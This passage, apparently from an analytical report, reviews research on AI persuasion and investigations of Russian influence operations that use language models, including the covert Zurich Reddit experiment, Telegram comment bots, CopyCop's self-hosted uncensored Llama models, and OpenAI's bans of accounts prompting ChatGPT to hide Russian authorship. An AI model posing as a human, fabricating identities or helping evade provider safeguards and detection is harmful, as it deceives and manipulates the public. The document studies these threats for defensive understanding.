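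Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments. In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession or a past trauma. Each condition should have produced about a third of the comments, so accounts outside the personalised condition must have invented identities too.

This makes it hard to know whether posters were persuaded because they found the argument convincing or because they trusted a made-up life story, which a human could have invented just as easily.

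Compared with human comments on the forum, the accounts' comments appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. Even so, the researchers report that no user raised a concern that AI had written them. If that is right, the accounts passed as members without closely imitating them.

But the lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that they could discuss fake AI accounts under the announcement without breaking a forum rule. Members who had suspicions earlier may have kept quiet because of that rule. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts before the announcement.

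### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and wrote that they would have refused permission (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). They objected that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics committee to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. According to The Decoder, the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent.

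The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that society needed to know how persuasive such models are in real discussions, that telling users would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, which may not work if members can't trust that they are talking to people.

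According to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university nevertheless considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The interim write-up is therefore the main record of the results.

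### Whether tuned text passes as human

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning made comments look more human, which the Zurich team did not measure. They had nine open-weight models reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, using equal numbers of each, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

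When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested the effect of giving the models more help, one step at a time.

| Help added | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down by about 2 to 6 points |
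| Relevant older posts by the same user | Down by about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Down for some models, up for others |

Fine-tuning mainly helped models already trained to follow instructions, and often made the others easier to detect. The researchers also had a model write 20 replies and kept the one most likely to pass as human, which made detection harder still. Even after these improvements, the classifier was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

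The two steps that helped consistently were both additions to the prompt. But Pagan and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on top of the other steps, so their results don't show how well it would work alone.

Making the replies harder to detect also made their meaning less similar to what the real users had said. On Reddit, the typical similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. An operator needs both the right tone and the right message, but these models tended to get worse at one as they improved at the other. Emotion was especially hard to imitate, which would be a disadvantage in a war channel where people express grief and anger.

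People are much easier to fool than a trained classifier. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written entirely by a model, and asked which was real. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks were right 61 per cent of the time, but only 56 per cent of the time when the model was Llama 3 70B, barely better than guessing. The models were not tuned and were simply instructed to behave like Reddit users.

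These participants knew that one of the discussions was fake, while people reading a forum usually have no such warning. But a forum's regulars might notice mistakes that a recruited participant would miss. Neither study tested Telegram posts or discussions of the war.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest persuasion experiments used conversations instead of forum comments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected nearly 77,000 responses from adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds.

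A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect. A 200-word message from the same model was about 3 points less effective than a conversation with it, which puts the message's effect at roughly 7 points. The message is the better comparison for most influence operations, since they mainly publish posts.

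Changing people's views of a candidate seems to be harder. A related study in *Nature* found that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The shift in the American trials was nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

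*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with human campaigners. A video of a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and AI conversations raised it by 20.3. Some of the difference may be due to the extra time and attention, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

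### Personalisation and tuning add little

Tailoring a message to its reader does little to make it more persuasive. In the *Science* study, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. In the Zurich experiment, the personalised condition did only slightly better than the generic one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

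If tailoring a message to an individual reader adds so little to its persuasiveness, matching the habits of the reader's community probably wouldn't add much more, although the two techniques are different. Community tuning might still help an account gain trust before it tries to persuade anyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of tuning than the Zurich team. They fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study, then compared each with an otherwise similar model without this tuning. Tuning increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The training data were conversations between people and AI, not a community's posts, but the result agrees with the Zurich experiment.

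A second method was more effective. The researchers trained another model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for the Llama models. It raised the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

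This is close to level 5, because the system learned from its audience's reactions, although the model that wrote the replies did not change. The method needed more than 56,000 conversations in which researchers measured people's opinions. An operator would usually have only likes, views and replies, which are much poorer evidence of whether a reader changed their mind.

Models were also more persuasive when they gave more facts, or at least claims that sounded factual. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. If the link between facts and persuasion holds in wartime, an operator would have a problem just after an explosion, when few facts are available. The operator's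 model could invent some, but people on the scene might quickly disprove them.

### Getting people to act

Operators may care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

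The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on attitudes among people who did not. An operation could therefore mobilise its sympathisers without changing anyone's opinion, and an ordinary opinion survey would not detect this.

### Persuasion outside a survey

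Most of these participants took part in paid surveys, so they had a reason to keep listening. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it an opening.

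This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss economics, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This can't fully explain the result, because even if only the other 60 per cent changed their views, they moved by an average of less than 0.06 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, since the chatbot was supposed to raise the subject in passing and at most once per session.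 The timing of the surveys may also have widened the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

An account on a forum can raise the subject more easily, because people who open a discussion about an explosion want to read about it. But they can scroll past any comment, and they rarely spend nine minutes on one, the average length of a conversation in the *Science* study.

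### Faking a majority

These experiments mostly tested one AI voice at a time, and so did the Zurich experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed studied 1,532 comments from that experiment, spread over 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion had just one. The Zurich results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a dozen accounts agree with one another, the "synthetic consensus" that Schroeder and colleagues fear.

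In laboratory studies, people often move towards the opinion in a social media post when the post appears to have wide support. It is less clear how they respond to groups of machines. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people went along with robots or virtual characters less than with other people on simple visual tasks. The pressure to conform to robots was stronger on uncertain tasks, such as judging someone's emotions. Several AI characters that shared a participant's identity could also encourage the participant to donate.

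When the facts of an attack are unclear, uncertainty and shared identity could both influence readers if an operator's accounts posed as members of their community. Because those accounts would also pretend to be human, readers might give their apparent agreement more weight than they would give to agreement within an openly artificial group.

Yin, a researcher at Purdue University, co-authored an experiment closer to a real operation. Bots running on language models either commented on news stories, casting doubt on true ones and supporting false ones, or replied to people's comments to argue with them. Both tactics made participants worse at telling true news from false. The bots' comments on stories also did more than their replies to discourage people from sharing real news.

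This supports the idea that AI comments can spread doubt, but it doesn't show that participants came to believe that most people held a different view. To test that, researchers would have to ask participants, before and after they read the comments, what they thought most people believed. They would also have to compare tuned accounts with prompted ones to learn whether community tuning makes a false majority more convincing.

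### People under fire or occupation

None of these experiments studied people under fire or occupation, and the results could be higher or lower among such people. Members of r/ChangeMyView invite others to argue with them. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because many Americans don't have firm views on it. Ukrainians who have lived through years of invasion are likely to have much firmer views on Russia and to be more suspicious of strangers who defend it.

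But they may have no firm view on who fired a particular missile an hour ago, and they may need an answer urgently to decide whether to stay in a shelter or leave town. A false answer could then do damage even if they stopped believing it by the evening, so the fact that persuasion fades over a month would offer little protection.

The petition results are also a poor guide to whether chatbots can persuade people to surrender, evacuate or evade mobilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the actions they measured required little of people. A conversation of a few minutes that persuades someone to sign a petition may not persuade a soldier to abandon a position.

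Surveys might miss such effects under occupation, where answering honestly about the war can be dangerous. A covert experiment would be even harder to justify than the one in Zurich, because a false message about an attack or an evacuation route could get someone killed. Researchers will probably have to rely on records of real operations, despite the limits of view counts.

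## Outside investigations of Russian operations that use language models

Two Russian operations have left enough public evidence for outsiders to partly work out how they use language models. One posts comments in the Telegram channels of occupied Ukraine, where a covert experiment would be too dangerous. The other publishes on hundreds of fake news sites, most of them aimed at Western readers. Investigators have not shown that either uses a model trained on the community it addresses.

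### A comment network in occupied Ukraine

Russia has blocked Ukrainian television in parts of the territory it occupies and has moved residents onto Russian phone and internet providers, which makes Telegram more important to them. In July 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and OpenMinds described a network of automated accounts that had been posting pro-Russian comments there. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and OpenMinds is a company that works for Ukraine and other governments to counter foreign influence.

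DFRLab's *Digital occupation* explains why an operator would post comments instead of starting a channel. Telegram has no home feed that shows people posts from unfamiliar channels, so a new channel has to build its own audience, but a comment can reach people who already follow another channel.

The investigators started with 2.9 million comments posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 110 channels linked to occupied territory. They looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical comments, especially when several accounts posted the same text, and found 3,634. They then searched more channels for these accounts and ended up with 316,790 comments in channels linked to occupied territory.

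Other details supported the identification. Many usernames were random strings of letters. One account was named "Maria Gorbunova" in December 2024 and had a male persona by May 2025, but kept the same username. Posting times did not help identify the accounts, because they were active at the same hours as real users.

The investigators do not estimate how often they mistook a talkative person for a bot. They also name no agency or company behind the accounts, so the link to the Russian state rests on what the comments promote. The accounts reportedly averaged 84 comments a day each in occupied-territory channels, but 316,790 comments from 3,634 accounts is only about 87 per account over the whole fifteen months. The daily average may include comments in other channels.

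The network's accounts wrote only about 3 per cent of all comments in the first 110 channels, but their share under a particular post could be much higher. Under one post in a channel for the town of Enerhodar, they wrote five of the six comments. A resident who opened that discussion would have seen an apparent majority, which is the effect that Schroeder and colleagues fear from AI swarms.

### Water, roads and Zelenskyy

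DFRLab and OpenMinds sorted the comments into 69 themes. They labelled 3,450 comments by hand and used keywords and GPT-4 to label the rest. By far the largest theme was criticism of Zelenskyy and other Ukrainian leaders, with 48,044 comments, or 15 per cent of the total. Many smaller themes concerned daily life under occupation:

| Theme in occupied-territory channels | Comments |
|---|---|
| Restoring the water supply | 9,591 |
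| Roads and other transport | 9,226 |
| Doctors and medical care | 5,663 |
| Restoring electricity or gas after attacks | 5,423 |
| Jobs and incomes | 4,457 |

The same accounts were also active in channels based in Russia, where they used almost the same themes in different proportions. Comments praising Russia made up nearly twice as large a share in the occupied territories as elsewhere. Part of the difference came from a separate group of accounts that posted mostly in occupied-territory channels and mostly praised Russian rule. Coordinated comments about repairs, utilities and jobs began in early April 2024, as this group appeared.

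This is tailoring by subject. An operator who writes that engineers are restoring the water supply needs to know that the taps are dry, which the occupation authorities already know, but not how people in Melitopol complain about it to their neighbours. Community tuning would mainly help with knowledge of how residents talk, and DFRLab and OpenMinds found little sign of such knowledge.

### After the Crocus City Hall attack and the Kursk offensive

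The accounts responded to news. In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. According to DFRLab, accounts in Russia-based channels quickly filled comment sections with praise for the security services and blamed Ukraine. When Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region that summer, the accounts told people not to panic and wrote about emergency payments, medicine and hospitals that were working normally.

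Both campaigns look like fast reactions to unexpected events, where community tuning should be most useful. But the published charts count comments by day, so they cannot show how many hours passed before the first comments appeared. The operators also had official positions to copy, since Putin publicly suggested a Ukrainian connection to the Crocus attack the day after it happened.

DFRLab and OpenMinds write that activity rose sharply in late July, but the Kursk offensive began on 6 August. Either the late July date is imprecise or some of these comments were not a response to the offensive.

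In the occupied territories, by contrast, most spikes apart from the anniversary of the invasion coincided with campaigns that the operators had started themselves. In early March 2024 the accounts warned of a third world war and blamed Ukraine and the West for the failure of the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals of 2014 and 2015. One such message appeared 103 times. At the end of May they praised Putin for all he had done for the "new regions". Only 200 comments in occupied-territory channels dealt with aid to Kursk. The evidence of quick reactions therefore comes mainly from channels for Russians, whom the study did not set out to investigate.

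### One account, 1,391 comments

On 11 May 2024 a single account posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats. It posted from 9.49 am to 11.47 pm, averaging one comment every 36 seconds. The comments covered 40 of the 69 themes, and almost a quarter mentioned Zelenskyy. DFRLab reports that the account adapted its comments to each conversation and replied to earlier messages.

One person could hardly keep up that pace for fourteen hours, so this is the study's best evidence of software that reads a discussion before replying. An untuned chatbot can do this if a program inserts the post and the existing replies into its prompt.

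The account was also an exception within the network, which DFRLab and OpenMinds describe as a whole as posting isolated comments without engaging other users. Only 29 of the account's comments, about 2 per cent, appeared in occupied-territory channels. The account adapted to conversations as level 3 requires, but it lasted one day, so it had no time to become a familiar member of any group.

### Garbled praise

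DFRLab and OpenMinds inferred the use of AI from the comments themselves. Many were grammatical but absurd, others strung words together with little meaning, and some were so muddled that they criticised Russia by accident. They think that nobody read the comments before they went out, and that the operators had a language model rewrite each message many times to avoid obvious duplicates. Even so, only about a third of the comments in occupied-territory channels were unique.

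Grammatical but nonsensical comments suggest a machine wrote them, though not necessarily a language model. Older "spinning" programs, which replace words with synonyms, make the same kind of mistake, and the leading chatbots of 2024 could write coherent Russian. The account that replied to other people's messages is stronger evidence of a language model than the garbled comments are.

These comments show little sign of skilful imitation. They averaged 120 characters, longer than real users' comments in the same channels, and were often exaggerated or too formal. A model tuned on residents' comments would probably have learned to be brief and informal. The comments most likely came from a prompted model, either commercial or self-hosted, which puts most of the network at level 1 or 2.

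This conclusion applies only to the accounts the investigators caught. They searched for high volume and repetition, so they would probably have missed an account that posted three original comments a day in a convincing local voice. They also did not measure how readers reacted. Residents may have ignored the clumsy comments or thought a strange neighbour wrote them.

### A fake American news site before and after AI

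Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, calls the operation behind the fake news sites CopyCop and treats it as the same network as Storm-1516, which is best known for its staged videos. One of CopyCop's early sites, DC Weekly, posed as a US news outlet.

Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. An article from that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

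In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch to compare the operation before and after it adopted AI. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed the site. Notes the model left in some articles revealed parts of its instructions, which were to write cynically about NATO and the American government and favourably about Republicans. The model had also scored some source articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to use.

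After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This figure is cautious because Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the site's busier months, not with the slow two months just before the change. But they had no comparable site without AI, so they cannot rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time. Copying and pasting was already very quick, so writing time is unlikely to have limited output. The model may have helped more by selecting articles and translating Russian ones.

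Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Their main measure is weak evidence for this because it reflects the mix of topics within each article rather than across the site. They estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of that mix, which rose on average from 0.29 to 0.45. A site with one article purely about football and another purely about tanks would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence. With AI, the operators could add the slant they wanted to articles from Fox News or Russian-language state media, so they no longer had to look for American articles that already had it.

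Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely than baseline to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

With only ten articles from each period, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. It also compared articles copied from other outlets with machine rewrites of such articles, so it provides little evidence about propaganda written from scratch. A closer test of that is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as foreign propagandists' own when a person improved the prompt or picked the best outputs.

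DC Weekly was a level 1 operation. Its operators produced more text by prompting a commercial model, with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, so they had little reason to do the extra work of tuning one.

### From OpenAI to a private server

The operators soon used the same method on the network's other sites. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), these sites had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, with uploads roughly every hour. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same leftover instruction for the model to take a conservative stance against President Macron's policies and side with working-class French people. Recorded Future judged that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

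Recorded Future describes this as tailoring articles to specific audiences, which is partly accurate. But "conservative" and "working-class" describe tens of millions of people, so the instruction is closer to a persona prompt than to community tuning. People also produced most of the articles that attracted attention. A month later, Recorded Future (2024) judged that the AI-written text would probably affect the coming elections less than the network's targeted stories.

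In October 2024 the Washington Post explained why the operators left commercial providers, in an investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal and based on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. The documents indicate that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who had fled to Moscow, ran the sites. In spring 2024 the sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems, and Dougan asked for money to build a server that could generate its own content. Some of the payments he received came from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

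Dougan denied running the sites or receiving such money and suggested that the documents were fabricated. Two months later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* similarly stated that the GRU had helped pay for the server, the apartment that housed it and at least 100 websites.

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that the data confirm funding from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The GRU officer in the Post's documents worked there as deputy director under a false name. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, found messages from May 2022 in which the same officer asked Dougan to post material about supposed American laboratories in Ukraine, and Dougan immediately did so. The evidence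 for GRU involvement is good, but how much of the funding went into AI is less certain.

The Post also reported that output grew sharply once the server was running. The network's total views since September 2023 rose from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October, which works out at about 5 million a month after May, compared with a little under 5 million a month before. An American election was also approaching, and one staged video about the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz drew nearly 5 million views within a day. These figures give little reason to think that the machine-written articles brought in many readers.

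The documents also indicate how the operation published quickly and understood its audience without a tuned model. The GRU officer once demanded that Dougan and other foreign journalists publish reports about dead mercenaries "within one hour", and promised bonuses. The operation in effect hired Dougan, an American, instead of tuning a model on Americans. McKenzie Sadeghi, a NewsGuard researcher, credited the network's success partly to his understanding of what Western audiences respond to.

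### Which models CopyCop uses

The CopyCop network had set up more than 300 websites in 2025 by September, including 94 aimed at Germany and 141 at France. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network's operators were running models on their own servers. It names two likely candidates, both uncensored versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta.

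Nobody at Recorded Future examined the server. Its analysts combined several clues:

| Clue | What it suggests | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover text in an article of February 2025 gave the model's knowledge cut-off as January 2023 | A model of roughly Llama 3's age | Models often misstate their own cut-off |
| At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model | The Llama family | Dougan could have been exaggerating or describing a plan |
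| French television footage of Dougan showed a script that starts a program for running models locally | Models on the operators' own machines | The program can run many different models |
| An address linked to Dougan hosted a login page for a chat interface of the kind people use with local models | The same | The page does not reveal which model is behind it |
| The two candidates were the most popular uncensored versions on public download sites | One of these two | An operator can choose a less popular version or make one |

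The first four clues support one another well on the general point. Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that the operators used self-hosted, uncensored models. It uses that phrase as American intelligence agencies do, to mean a probability of 80 to 95 per cent.

The case for the two specific versions is much weaker, because it depends on an inexact date and on their popularity. In its summary, Recorded Future calls their use "likely", meaning a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but in the detailed analysis it says only that one of them is "potentially" in use. It also calls the base model Llama 3.1 at one point, although both candidates are built on the earlier Llama 3, and the March 2023 cut-off it cites is the one Meta gives for Llama 3. The evidence does not support a description much more precise than "a small uncensored Llama model".

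### What "uncensored" means

"Uncensored" means only that someone has removed a model's refusals. This does not teach the model how any group of people talks, so CopyCop belongs at level 2 on current evidence.

The change may even have made the operation clumsier. Recorded Future notes that removing refusals can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. In some articles, the model had generated a reply to the operators instead of completing the task, saying that the text was unclear and requesting more context. In June 2025 one site published an "exclusive" about Russia's plans to retaliate for a Ukrainian drone attack on its airbases, which ended with the model's generated comments on how clear and objective the rewrite was.

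At the Moscow event, Dougan complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune a Western one. Recorded Future's report supports the claim that he asked for the articles, but does not establish that TASS supplied them or that anyone trained a model on them. The company's shorter blog post, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, nevertheless states that the models were "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources".

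Even if someone did, this would not be community tuning in the sense that matters here, because TASS speaks for the operation's sponsor. A model tuned on its articles would probably become more reliably pro-Russian, just as training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's leaders. It would not learn to write like a Texan or a French monarchist, and it might sound more like a Russian news agency, which would make a site that claims to be from Texas less convincing.

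The sites show limited attention to local detail. By the time of the report, only six of the 35 new sites aimed at the United States had published the operation's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 published rewritten news. The network also added pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but the Turkish and Ukrainian pages still carried the website template's sample title, "The World Times".

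A site that posed as a grassroots movement for the independence of Alberta, a Canadian province, came closest to joining a community. Unlike most of the other sites, it had its own accounts on TikTok, YouTube and another social network. A model tuned on Albertan separatists' posts would be useful for those accounts, but Recorded Future reports no evidence of one.

### Reports since late 2025

As of early December 2026, no public investigation appears to have documented an influence operation that trained a model on its target community's posts. The most recent accounts describe simpler methods. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that most "Kremlinbots" are now chatbots programmed with Kremlin narratives. The article draws on an interview with Yuliia Dukach, who co-wrote the Telegram study. This kind of programming is done through instructions, so it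 belongs at level 1 or 2.

A Russian security agency did try to build a more ambitious system on an open-weight model, but to monitor posts rather than write them. According to Meduza's *The Russian ‘counterterrorism’ unit behind Alexei Navalny’s poisoning* (2026), a branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, commissioned a system based on Llama 2 in spring 2024 to search news outlets and social media for signs of dissent. The project collapsed after a year and a half. One failed contract is weak evidence of what other Russian agencies can do, but it shows that access to a free model does not guarantee a working system.

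### What outsiders cannot see

All of these investigators worked mainly from finished text and the infrastructure around it. They could not inspect the machines that held the model, its training data and its instructions.

Community tuning would be especially hard to recognise this way. If a comment sounds exactly like a resident of Melitopol, its author might be a tuned model, a prompted model with some real comments pasted into its instructions, or a resident. A tuned model can also work with shorter instructions because it has already learned the voice, so a careless operator has less to publish by accident.

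Copied phrases could be a clue that a model was tuned, since Jiang and colleagues found that most of the synthetic tweets they checked were already in their model's training data. But a prompted model can also copy the examples in its prompt. To tell a tuned model from a prompted one, investigators would need the model's files, the operators' records or testimony from someone who worked on the system.

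## Disclosures by AI companies and governments, and leaked documents

An AI company can read the prompts that outside investigators can only infer from finished posts. But once someone copies an answer out of ChatGPT, OpenAI has to search the web for it like anyone else. Leaked files can show what an operator planned or tried to sell, though sales material may describe a system that never worked.

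### A think tank made of other people's articles

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the users promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian and mostly asked for comments in English, with instructions to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some carried the institute's name, and others came from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary readers.

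OpenAI checked 36 articles that the Burke Institute's website credited to its experts and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the site. Kate Hooper and two colleagues wrote one of the 34, on migration, for the Migration Policy Institute, but the Burke Institute's site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. Other articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One on German politics mentions "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours.

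The site's list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also named at least three current or former experts at an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute "strongly rejects" an article in *Le Monde* that drew on OpenAI's findings. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but doesn't know how they were connected to the users in Russia.

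The same users also worked on Telegram channels. One had ChatGPT write German posts for a channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another had it draw logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels in Russian. The profile of one channel, "American Observer", advertised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which apparently nobody had asked ChatGPT to correct.

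These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's own accounts had few, and its posts drew little attention. OpenAI does not say how many followers were real or lived in the countries concerned. It put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. Category Three here means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

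Telling a model to hide its user's Russian origins removes one kind of giveaway but does not teach it how the regulars of a German Telegram group talk. The operators mostly avoided that problem by posing as experts. Readers expect a think tank to sound formal and slightly foreign, so posing as one takes much less inside knowledge than posing as a neighbour.

### Rybar's ready-made comments

Rybar is a Russian military blogging network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users linked to Rybar. These users translated and wrote posts for Rybar's own accounts, which is not necessarily deceptive. But the main user also produced batches of short English comments, and OpenAI found many of them, word for word, on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

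One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether a machine wrote the text.

Follower counts do not fully explain the difference in views, since the large account got roughly one view for every four followers and the small one got one for every fifteen. The tweets also differed in wording, and six tweets are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of follower count. The comparison is still better than most because the same person requested all the texts from the same model at the same time. Tuning a model will not help much if the account it writes for has hardly any readers.

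The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could sell and to edit a plan for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these pitches.

### Invented experts and invented partners

The same report covers an account, also probably Russian, that was used to write long articles for African news websites. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

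The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled. The operation's Facebook pages had at most about 3,000 followers. But real news sites had published the Godsin articles, so OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four, above the Burke Institute and Rybar.

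Such ratings can change. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of an operation, apparently run by a Russian marketing company, that OpenAI had first disrupted a year earlier. The operation criticised Ukraine in English and praised Russia's role in Africa in French. OpenAI had originally rated it Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have become its partners. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two after Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, and other researchers found that the operators had probably invented the partnerships and exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites.

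By 2025 the operators were using ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos, and sometimes to write prompts for another company's video model. OpenAI does not know which one. Videos on the operation's TikTok channel had between 87 and 63,300 views. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone outside the operation had shared or cited its YouTube videos.

### When ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

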